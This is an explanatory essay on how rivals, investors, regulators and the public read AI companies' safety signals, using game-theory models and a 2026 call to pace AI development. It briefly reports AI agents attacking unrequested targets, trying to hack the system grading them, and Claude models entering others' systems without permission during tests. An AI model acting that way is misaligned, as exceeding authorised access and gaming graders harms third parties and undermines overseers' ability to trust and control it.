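# How AI safety signals are misread by rivals, investors, regulators and the public

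## What an AI safety signal is and what counts as misreading it

AI companies, and the governments that oversee or fund them, often act in the name of safety. They publish warnings, propose laws, pay for safety research and sometimes hold back a finished model from release. Outsiders usually have to infer the reasons for these acts. This makes each act a signal, meaning something people can observe and use to draw conclusions about what they cannot observe, such as intent or capability.

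The terms used here come from game theory. The sender is the party that acts or speaks, and an audience is any party that draws a conclusion from it. The sender's type is the hidden fact an audience wants to know. For an AI developer, this is usually whether it would accept losses for the sake of safety. A developer that would is called "sincere" and one that would not is called "strategic", though real organisations often fall somewhere between. An audience's prior is what it believed about the sender before the sender acted or spoke.

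Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applied these ideas to AI companies. "Beneficence signaling" is Rosenstock's term for all the ways developers can convey to one another, users, regulators and the public that their technology and their way of building it benefit society. Press releases and ethics principles count, but so does anything else a company visibly does or leaves undone, and the company does not choose which of these people treat as evidence. The same act can therefore mean different things to different audiences. Its meaning can also differ from what the company intended without any deceit. Rosenstock points out that the staff who write a company's ethics principles may describe their own intentions honestly and still produce a document that is useless for predicting what the company will do.

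### When an act reveals its sender

Cheap talk is a message that the sender gives up nothing to send and the audience cannot check when it arrives. A strategic developer can say it is devoted to safety as easily as a sincere one can, so the statement alone should not change what the audience believes. A costly signal is an act that gives the audience information because a sender without the quality being signalled would lose too much by copying it.

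Let B be the reward for being believed, such as customers' trust or lighter supervision. Let c_s be the cost of the act to a sincere sender and c_t its cost to a strategic one. The act reveals the type when

c_s ≤ B < c_t

If B = 6, c_s = 4 and c_t = 9, a sincere developer gains 6 − 4 = 2 by acting, so it acts. A strategic developer would lose 9 − 6 = 3, so it doesn't. The types separate, and an audience that gave the developer a 30% chance of being sincere can become nearly certain after seeing the act. If c_t falls to 5, the strategic developer gains 1 by copying, so both types act and the audience's estimate stays at 30%. This is called pooling. The types also pool if c_s rises to 7 with c_t at 9, because then neither type acts and the audience learns nothing from inaction.

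The same act can cost the two types different amounts even when both lose the same money. Suppose a delay costs either developer 9 in lost revenue. The sincere developer also cares about the harm that the delay prevents, and if it values preventing that harm at 5, its net cost is only 4. The strategic developer bears the full 9. Costs can also differ because one sender already has what the signal requires. Rosenstock gives the example of the Thomson's gazelle, which leaps high when it sees a predator and so displays an agility that it needs for escape anyway. Harmless frogs, by contrast, can grow the bright colours of poisonous ones.

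So the difference between the costs matters more than their size. Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, reach a similar result for job applications and start-up pitches. Generative AI makes an impressive application easier to produce, but in their model this can lead an evaluator to make more or fewer mistakes, depending on how it changes experts' signals compared with those of non-experts.

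A larger reward can also stop the signal from working. If B rises from 6 to 10, the strategic developer gains 1 by copying the act, even though the act is as burdensome as before. An audience that rewards visible caution more generously may therefore learn less from it. A reward from a second audience, such as buyers impressed by a dangerous-sounding model, can have the same effect.

A signal may also be a poor guide to what its sender does later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise reassures them only if even a highly aggressive United States would expect to lose more than it gained by breaking it. Otherwise an aggressive government could feign restraint until it had the capability, then break its promise. Patell and Guest add that a government's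 type can change, since officials leave office and those who stay revise their aims. Companies change leaders and owners as well, so a sacrifice that revealed a developer's type in one year is weaker evidence a few years later.

### What safety acts cost

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a standard list of ways to make a signal costly. A sender can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the outset, for instance in testing facilities. It can also take on installment costs, which fall due later, or reducible costs, which it pays up front and may offset over time. CSET defines a costly signal by what the sender loses if it backs down. This definition fits promises well but sunk costs less well,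 because the sender has already paid those whether or not it keeps its word. Sunk costs distinguish a sincere sender from a strategic one only if the strategic sender would not have spent the money.

Warning publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe costs less money than the other common safety acts, although it may frighten customers or invite regulation. A warning is no longer "cheap talk", in the game-theory sense, once the audience can check it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes two competing labs that each hold private evidence of danger and must decide whether to show it to the other. A lab that discloses selectively to make the danger look worse can undermine trust in all the evidence the two share. A warning is most credible when the rival is already close to verifying it on its own.

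A company also spends little when it proposes a rule. It faces compliance costs only if the rule passes, and then its competitors face them too. If the rule would weigh more heavily on smaller firms than on the company that proposed it, a strategic company could profit from the rule even if nobody believed in its good intentions, so the separating condition would fail.

Safety spending is harder to fake because the money is actually spent. But outsiders seldom know what it bought, and the developer recovers some of it. CSET lists investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, among the reducible costs. A developer with no interest in safety might pay for the same research because customers want products they can understand.

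Delaying or withholding a model can be the most expensive safety signal. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a leading model earns good margins for only a few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens that period. This applies to a model that is finished and ahead of its rivals. A developer whose model is not ready, or which lacks the computing power to serve it, gives up far less and can present an unavoidable delay as restraint. An audience can't judge the signal without knowing how ready the model was, and usually only the developer knows that.

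### Four readings of one act

Audiences tend to explain a safety act in one of four ways.

Rivals may read a safety signal as weakness, taking it to mean that the sender has fallen behind or is about to give up ground. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, responding to talk of a slowdown: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent was describing what a pause would lead to, not the motives of people who want one. Still, an official who thinks this way will expect a rival government to see a pausing country as vulnerable.

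Audiences may read a safety signal as advertising, reasoning that a product too dangerous to sell must be powerful. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls that Anthropic called its Mythos model too dangerous to release, that the company's valuation then jumped, and that two months later the model was on sale with some guardrails added.

They may suspect regulatory capture, where regulation serves the regulated firms instead of the public. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) includes an early form of this charge, quoting a critic who accused the movement for beneficial AI of trying to stop "anyone they do not like" from developing the technology.

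Or they may take the act as sincere caution, and conclude that the sender believes in the danger and is paying to reduce it.

Each audience has a stake in reading safety signals correctly. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage observes that credible signals would benefit competitors as well as developers, governments and citizens, because a company that knows its rival is taking precautions need not cut corners to keep up. Overestimating a developer's safety has different consequences from underestimating it.

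| Audience | Price of trusting too much | Price of trusting too little |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers and governments | They slow down for a competitor that has not slowed | They race against a competitor that would have held back |
| Investors | They pay for capabilities or safeguards that exist mainly in the announcement | They undervalue a company whose caution prevents expensive accidents |
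| Regulators | They write rules that shelter the firm that suggested them | They ignore a true warning from the people with the best information |
| The public | People rely on systems that are less safe than they sound | People dismiss a real danger and oppose precautions against it |

Two audiences can hold the same belief and still act differently because they have different stakes. A regulator who thinks regulatory capture is unlikely may guard against it anyway, because a bad rule is hard to repeal. This caution does not show that the regulator has misjudged the company.

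### What counts as a misreading

A misreading is a conclusion, whether too suspicious or too trusting, that the signal and the other available evidence do not support. By this standard, someone who correctly guesses a motive without evidence has misread the signal, while someone deceived by a careful fraud has not necessarily done so. Often the evidence can neither establish a motive nor rule it out, and the reading is then contested. For example, Marcus's sequence of events, a jump in valuation followed by a release, is what one would expect if the talk of danger was salesmanship, but also if Anthropic needed two months to build the guardrails, so it would be a misreading to be sure of either explanation.

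Three situations look like misreading but are not. The first is a correct reading of mixed motives. A company may delay a model both because it fears misuse and because a reputation for caution attracts corporate customers. People who conclude that both are true have understood the delay, even if the company objects. They go wrong only if they treat the commercial benefit as proof that the fear was false. The opposite mistake is to treat evidence of real concern as proof that self-interest played no part. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* discusses critics who said that Elon Musk's warnings about AI were a way to win the technical race or to raise sales. It replies that Musk had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the argument, and that the theory therefore "falls flat". The donation is evidence against pure salesmanship, but $10 million was a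 small sum for Musk, and mixed motives would also fit the facts.

An unnoticed signal is also different from a misread one, because people who never heard of a safety report have drawn no conclusion from it. Publicity helps when a signal has gone unnoticed, but an audience that already suspects advertising sees more publicity as more advertising.

Critics may also disagree about how large the risk is. A sceptic quoted in the same survey called AI safety proposals "a non-solution to a non-problem". Someone can hold that view and still think every safety researcher is honest. One way to distinguish this disagreement from distrust of the sender is to ask what would change the critic's mind. A critic who would be persuaded by the company's internal records doubts the sender, while one who would be persuaded by an experiment on the technology doubts the risk.

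### "Decoding Intentions" and the quarrel at OpenAI

*Decoding Intentions* is a good first case because it analysed how people read safety signals and then became a signal that people read in conflicting ways.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote mainly for policymakers who worry about misjudging other countries. They use the term "multivalent signaling" for sending more than one signal, and CSET notes that the signals can reinforce or contradict each other. A single message can also divide its audiences. When the US government promotes "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights and privacy, it affirms values that some partners share, but it risks a breach with those who do not and invites charges of hypocrisy. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about the costs of signals differently from governments.

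The passage that caused trouble compared Anthropic with OpenAI. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner saw this as a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and wrote that Anthropic wanted to promote industry norms and did not plan to recover the money through a larger market share. OpenAI had published a "system card" with its GPT-4 model, describing the model's risks and how it had been tested. Researchers thought well of the card, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged it less effective as a broader sign of commitment to safety because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant that launch to be a quiet research preview, built on a model already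 in wide use. Competitors still rushed to respond, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster.

Anthropic gave something up by delaying Claude, but outsiders could only estimate how ready Claude was and how much it could have earned, so they couldn't be sure whether a strategic company would have found the delay too expensive. The delay also isn't enough to establish Anthropic's motive. Sincere caution is a plausible but contested explanation. A company that hoped to attract safety-minded staff and friendly regulators might also have waited, if it expected those gains to outweigh the lost sales.

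Toner was also on OpenAI's board, which changed what the report meant to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Altman complained in an email that the report put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, according to a *New York Times* account relayed in Noor Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the report as academic work on policy. Both can be right, because whatever Toner intended, readers usually give an insider's criticism extra credence, knowing that insiders have reasons to keep quiet. Ilya Sutskever, a fellow director who later voted to dismiss Altman, said in a deposition that he too had thought it strange for her to publish the article.

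Some coverage did misread the report. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* says the report accused OpenAI of deliberately fuelling the hype around AI. The report used "deliberate" to describe Anthropic's decision to hold back, and treated the rush after ChatGPT as a side effect OpenAI had not sought.

Accounts of what Altman did next conflict. In a 2024 interview covered by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner said that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board. According to The Decoder, Altman reportedly called his own approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist quoted by Willison (2023), thought the report was a pretext, because removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority that he could have used to appoint friendly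 directors. That would explain why so few pages caused such a stir, but it rests on reasoning about votes, with no direct evidence of what Altman wanted.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid", and people immediately read the dismissal as a safety signal. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about catastrophe from AI. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports Toner's reply that the board had acted over trust and did not want to slow the company down. Toner was an interested party, so her denial alone is weak evidence. But it matches the reason the board gave at the time, and she later supported it with details, including that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Khosla cited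 the directors' beliefs but none of their actions. The evidence favours Toner's account, although she had also said that even the destruction of OpenAI might be consistent with its mission, which gave suspicious readers a reason to doubt her. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman's candour was still in dispute in May 2026, when Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Toner and Sutskever against him in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

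## How five audiences read the September 2026 call to slow AI development

On Saturday, 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. By the following Tuesday, his main competitors, the US president, the Chinese foreign ministry and the stock market had all reacted. The CSET report reached many of its readers through a boardroom quarrel. The reactions to Amodei's essay are easier to compare because he addressed everyone at once and they responded within the same few days.

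### The weeks before the essay

Each audience already had a recent reason to be worried or annoyed. On 1 September, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" cybersecurity level in the company's risk framework, meaning that misuse or weak controls could open new routes to severe harm. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems without permission during security tests. Chen (2026) recounts both announcements in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, written for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper.

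Between those two dates, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote a post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, where Coxon had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post with a count of 172 million views. Coxon added that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt", which answered the charge of advertising four days before Amodei published anything.

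The same week, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, or copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of the company's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage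 was small, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm that they had. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. An open letter had asked for a pause in 2023, but Amodei thought a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that with current models, an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

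His plan had three steps, and he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. These proposals would cost Anthropic very different amounts.

| Proposal | Who has to act | Likely cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, who work inside each company with access like an employee's | Anthropic, alone and at once; Amodei asked governments to require the same of others | Outsiders can see its failures and report them |
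| Democratic coordination on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Leading companies in democratic countries, with government support | Slower progress, which its American rivals would share |
| Global coordination, as far as governments can verify compliance | The US and other democracies, together with authoritarian states | Slower progress, which Chinese rivals would share too |
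| Chip restrictions on China | The US government | Little or nothing, since the burden falls on competitors |

The evaluators were the only part of the proposal that Anthropic committed to on its own. Amodei named METR, which tests AI models, as a possible evaluator, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how the company trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic already publishes risk reports that run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, seized on that sentence in her article *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) as an admission that long reports need not be complete.

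This was the most informative part of the essay under the separating condition, because a company with a lot to hide has more to lose from letting in outside evaluators than a company with little to hide. How much more depends on what the evaluators may publish and whether the company can send them away.

But in the passages on China, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He wanted Washington to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of Chinese hands. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted action against chip smugglers and against Chinese developers who use foreign data centres over the internet. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. In the meantime, according to a Reuters report that Chen cites, he wanted the democracies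 to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead.

Amodei assured readers that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This may have made the plan easier to accept in Washington, but it also made the plan weaker evidence of a willingness to accept losses, because by his own account neither his company nor his country would give up its position if the plan worked.

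### Rival developers

Sam Altman replied the same day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and promised to admit independent evaluators on similar terms. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), by a software developer who prefers OpenAI's products, quoted the reply and called it important because the two men agree on so little. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), which dismissed the essay as marketing, said that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and xAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed.

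Support from competitors is some evidence that they didn't see the essay as an attempt to hold them back. If they had, they would probably have objected, or at least waited. But a slowdown that bound every leading company could also benefit them all, since each could spend less on the race without falling behind. Their support fits shared alarm and shared commercial interest about equally well. Karpf (2026), who doubts that the industry should police itself, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed the slowdown.

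Altman's reply covered only part of the plan. He accepted the evaluators outright and the slowdown in principle, but he set no limit on OpenAI's own progress and did not mention chips or China. He was blunter about the danger in an interview with *Fortune*, saying that safety standards were "not at a place" to push capabilities much further, but he still didn't commit OpenAI to anything.

OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators also made Anthropic's less informative. Admitting them sets a developer apart if it is the only one to do so, but a promise to admit them no longer distinguishes the leading developers once all of them have made it. The evaluators may still make every company safer, and differences could show later in how much access each company gives them once they arrive.

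### The US government

President Trump disputed the danger itself. On Sunday, 13 September, he likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who raise scenarios that will not happen, though he also spoke of putting guardrails in place. Asked whether the industry should slow down, he said that the US was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The "negative forces" remark was hostile to the people giving the warnings, but it is poor evidence of what Trump thought about Amodei's motives, because someone who thinks a danger is unreal will dismiss honest and dishonest warnings alike.

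Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, said on Sunday that Congress would not lead the way in regulating AI safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but warned that losing the American edge would threaten national security. On Tuesday he added that a moratorium would hand that edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, compares this with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that AI companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China is also important.

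Amodei had asked governments to require outside evaluators, but he had not proposed a moratorium. If Johnson meant the essay, he misread it. He may have meant the wider debate, since Roytburg (2026) notes in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that some proposals that weekend called for the government to impose a slowdown.

The officials and Amodei largely agreed about China, which weakened his case for slowing down. He had warned that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and Johnson took the same view as a reason not to stop. Amodei saw the difficulty, telling CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China chose not to slow. The chip restrictions look like part of his answer, because a country with a longer lead can devote more time to safety without falling behind. The restrictions therefore have a purpose within the safety plan, whatever their effect on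 Anthropic's sales.

### Beijing

Chinese state media responded before the government did. In an editorial that Sunday, the *Global Times* said that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety but was really a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The newspaper then published a report quoting three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The report, which also appears in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), cites as further evidence that some Western media had questioned Amodei's intentions too.

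China's foreign ministry was more careful than English-language readers may have realised. On Monday its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, in the translation in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In Chinese, Guo spoke of spreading "various threat narratives". State television described the question he was answering as one about American AI companies calling China's AI development a threat to the US, according to *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. On that account, Guo was objecting to claims that China is a threat, but "fear-mongering" sounds like a dismissal of the warning about runaway AI made two days earlier.

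The wording of the question supports this. According to *中国外交部：散播各种威胁叙事只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the reporter asked about the slowdown and the alleged Chinese danger together. One complication is that by Monday the reporter was attributing both to "Elon Musk and others". Musk had endorsed a slowdown, but Xinhua attributes the argument about China to Amodei.

A day later Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify its answer and to say how China assessed the risks of AI, including its use in making biological weapons. Guo replied that China took the risks seriously and that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026) also records that Chinese authorities had released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework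 on Monday, the day of the "fear-mongering" remark. The ministry had a diplomatic reason to sound moderate, because Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI governance on 24 September. Even so, anyone who concluded from Monday's remark that Beijing thought the dangers of AI were invented had misread it.

State media's reading is harder to judge. They described the proposals largely accurately, since Amodei had openly asked for restrictions on China. But they also treated those restrictions as the purpose of the whole essay, even though the commitment to evaluators put no burden on China. Xiao's point about competition is consistent with their reading, but Amodei may instead have sincerely believed that the US needs a lead before it can safely slow down. His motive for the chip request is contested, and the *Global Times* was wrong to write as if it were settled.

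By Wednesday the argument had broadened further. Qi quotes Chinese experts who held that the Americans calling for a slowdown and the Americans rejecting one shared the aim of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, predicted that "no company will actually slow down". If both slowing down and refusing to slow down count as containment, nothing Amodei could have written would have counted against the charge. The charge might still be true, but the essay was no longer evidence for it, and these experts were relying on what they already believed.

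China's commerce ministry may also have reacted to the essay. According to Stan, the ministry called it further proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony" in AI. If so, the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as American policy, even though the president had just rejected its main request. But ABC News connects the ministry's complaints to the accusations about distillation, so the remark may have had nothing to do with Amodei.

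Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked that if the US wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The question applies whatever anyone's motives are, so even a Chinese official who fully believed Amodei's warning could ask it.

### Investors and the public

Investors could first trade on the essay on Monday, 14 September. By mid-morning, Roytburg reported, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was down more than 3%, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a common measure of chip shares, was down almost 6%. The chipmakers Intel, AMD and Marvell were down 5% to 6%. But Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%.

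Those three gainers are among the biggest buyers of AI chips. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, attributed the split to their spending. As long as AI improves quickly, he said, the large cloud companies have to keep building data centres. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the returns on what they already own, so their cash flow rises while Nvidia's orders fall. He compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which also raised its cash flow.

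The pattern fits a forecast of lower chip spending much better than a judgement about Amodei's sincerity. A slowdown would cut chip orders just as much whether he wanted it for selfish reasons or for safety, so a trader could sell Nvidia without forming any view of his motives. If investors had read the essay mainly as an advertisement for powerful AI, chipmakers would probably have gained, because demand for a better product means demand for more computing. If they had expected a catastrophe, they would have had little reason to buy Alphabet. They also could not trade on their opinion of Anthropic itself. Karpf notes that the company was still preparing to sell shares to the public, and it did not list until 19 November.

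A fall in Nvidia's shares could make sense even if investors thought a slowdown was unlikely. If traders believed that a real slowdown would take 30% off Nvidia's value, a rise of ten percentage points in its probability would justify a 3% fall. Luria doubted that the labs were slowing, because none had announced a halt to training. Dan Ives, another technology analyst, doubted that spending would fall. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic eased off, Meta and others would use the time to catch up, and that China was not slowing down.

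Other pressures on markets that day make the call's effect hard to isolate. Brent crude oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. These pressures could have pulled down most shares. They don't explain as well why chip buyers rose while chip sellers fell, but they may have deepened the sellers' fall, since chip shares tend to swing more than the market. Amazon doesn't fit Luria's account neatly, because it spends heavily on data centres and still fell about 1.6%.

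There is less evidence of how the American public read the call. Mok reproduces Coxon's post with 801,000 likes, but people in any country could have liked it, and liking a warning from someone who had just quit Anthropic does not show trust in the company's chief executive.

### One signal or several

The audiences may have reacted differently because they drew different conclusions from the same proposal, or because they were responding to different proposals in the same essay.

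The Chinese foreign ministry provides the best evidence that the choice of proposal mattered. Speaking for the same government on both days, Guo condemned threat narratives when asked about the alleged danger from China and called for stronger safeguards when asked about the danger from AI. His answer changed with the part of the essay the reporter raised. Altman was also selective and took up the evaluators but not China. Investors had a strong reason to care about the demand for chips but little reason to care about evaluators.

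The audiences disagreed partly because they focused on different parts of the proposal, but also because they had different stakes and priors. Johnson and the *Global Times* drew opposite conclusions from the part about American leadership. Johnson took the need to stay ahead of China as a reason to keep going, while the newspaper saw it as the real reason for the call to slow down. On the slowdown itself, Altman said he agreed, Luria saw no real change in behaviour and Ma saw a ploy.

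Combining the proposals may also have reduced what anyone could learn from them. Suppose Anthropic gains 5 from being believed, and would lose 2 by admitting evaluators if it is sincere but 7 if it is strategic. Only a sincere company would admit them. Now suppose admitting evaluators also makes Washington more likely to restrict Chinese competitors, which is worth 3 to either type. The strategic company's net loss falls to 7 − 3 = 4, which is less than the 5 it gains from being believed, so it would admit evaluators too. Observers could then no longer use the commitment to tell a sincere company from a strategic one.

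Whether this happened in September 2026 depends on how much the evaluators helped the chip request. They may not have helped much, because the US was already restricting chip sales and Amodei could have asked it to continue without letting evaluators into his offices. A reader who was suspicious of the chip request therefore had reason to discount the evaluators somewhat, but little reason to ignore them.

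A single case can show that audiences sometimes respond to different parts of one message, but not how often they do. It also cannot show how Beijing would have responded to an essay that left out the chips, because Amodei did not publish one. The distillation dispute and the coming summit would have influenced the Chinese response to almost any American proposal that week. To separate these influences, researchers would have to show different versions of the text to comparable readers.

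### What Anthropic and the White House did next

Anthropic began to carry out the one promise it had made alone. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the company had started working with embedded evaluators. That is better evidence than the promise was, but how much better still depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September advocated similar steps across the industry, according to the same essay. Sixteen days earlier, Trump had dismissed the warnings about AI as scenarios that would not happen. His administration could want outside checks without changing its mind about those warnings, because a president who wants to win the AI race can still want to know what AI developers are doing.

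Embedded evaluators help outsiders check what a company does, but they do not limit how fast it may improve its models. Amodei's first essay took its title from its request for such a limit. The evaluators' arrival therefore does not show whether Ma was right to predict that no company would slow down. The essay may have contributed to the accord, but so may the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and the security incidents that the companies had disclosed. The order of events is not enough to establish which of them did.

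In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for steps towards a hotline on which the US and China could report AI incidents to each other, while urging it not to loosen export controls. A hotline is a modest answer to Lee's question, since two governments can warn each other of accidents without sharing chips.

The same essay proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI risk closely, complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei had again opened with AI's great potential and asserted, without much argument, that things would go well if everyone did their jobs. For readers already convinced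 of the danger, this optimism needed defending more than any other part of the essay.

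## Why a message to several audiences can lose or gain credibility

Amodei put his call to slow down in one essay that rivals, investors and two governments could all read. Writing to each of them privately might have made him either more or less credible. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when to expect each result. Their model covers only cheap talk, so it applies to what developers say about danger and not to the models they withhold or the money they spend.

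### Two states and two audiences

In the model, the sender knows which of two states of the world is true. Two audiences do not know this, and each must choose between two actions.

Suppose an AI developer has tested a new model and knows whether it is dangerous (state 1) or safe (state 2). A rival company building a similar model wants to delay its own release if the developer's model is dangerous and go ahead if it is safe. Investors want to fund the developer's project only if the model is safe. What one audience does makes no difference to the other.

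The developer cares about both decisions. Its payoff is the sum of what it gets from each audience:

| | Model is dangerous | Model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rival acts on the truth | v1 | v2 |
| Investors act on the truth | w1 | w2 |
| Either audience acts on a false belief | 0 | 0 |

v1 measures how much better off the developer is when the rival knows about a real danger than when the rival wrongly thinks the model is safe. If v1 is negative, the developer would rather fool the rival.

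A message is credible if the developer has no reason to lie in either state. In a private talk with the rival, a developer with a dangerous model gets v1 by admitting the danger and 0 by denying it. It therefore tells the truth if v1 is at least 0, and the same reasoning applies to v2 when the model is safe. In public, one statement moves both audiences at once, so the developer compares the sum of its two payoffs with 0. The conditions for credibility are:

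- in private with the rival: v1 ≥ 0 and v2 ≥ 0
- in private with the investors: w1 ≥ 0 and w2 ≥ 0
- in public: v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0

If the condition fails, an audience that understands the developer's incentives ignores the message and acts on its prior belief. Let π be the rival's prior probability of danger, x1 its gain from delaying when the danger is real, and x2 its gain from going ahead when the model is safe. Without a credible message, the rival delays only if πx1 ≥ (1 − π)x2. A rival that puts the probability of danger at 30% and values the two gains equally will go ahead.

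Audiences can also ignore a developer that would have been honest. If nobody listens, the developer has no reason to say anything meaningful, and then nobody has a reason to listen. Farrell and Gibbons think a developer can usually get audiences to listen by pointing out that it gains from being believed if its claim is true and would not gain if the claim were false.

### The five cases

Different values of v and w produce five cases. The numbers below are illustrative.

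| Case | v1, v2 (rival) | w1, w2 (investors) | Public sums | Who can believe the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 3, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 6 | Both, in private and in public |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 2 | −1, 4 | 2, 6 | The rival in private, both in public |
| Subversion | 3, 2 | −5, 4 | −2, 6 | The rival in private, nobody in public |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −2, 2 | 1, 1 | Nobody in private, both in public |
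| No communication | 3, −1 | 2, −2 | 5, −3 | Nobody |

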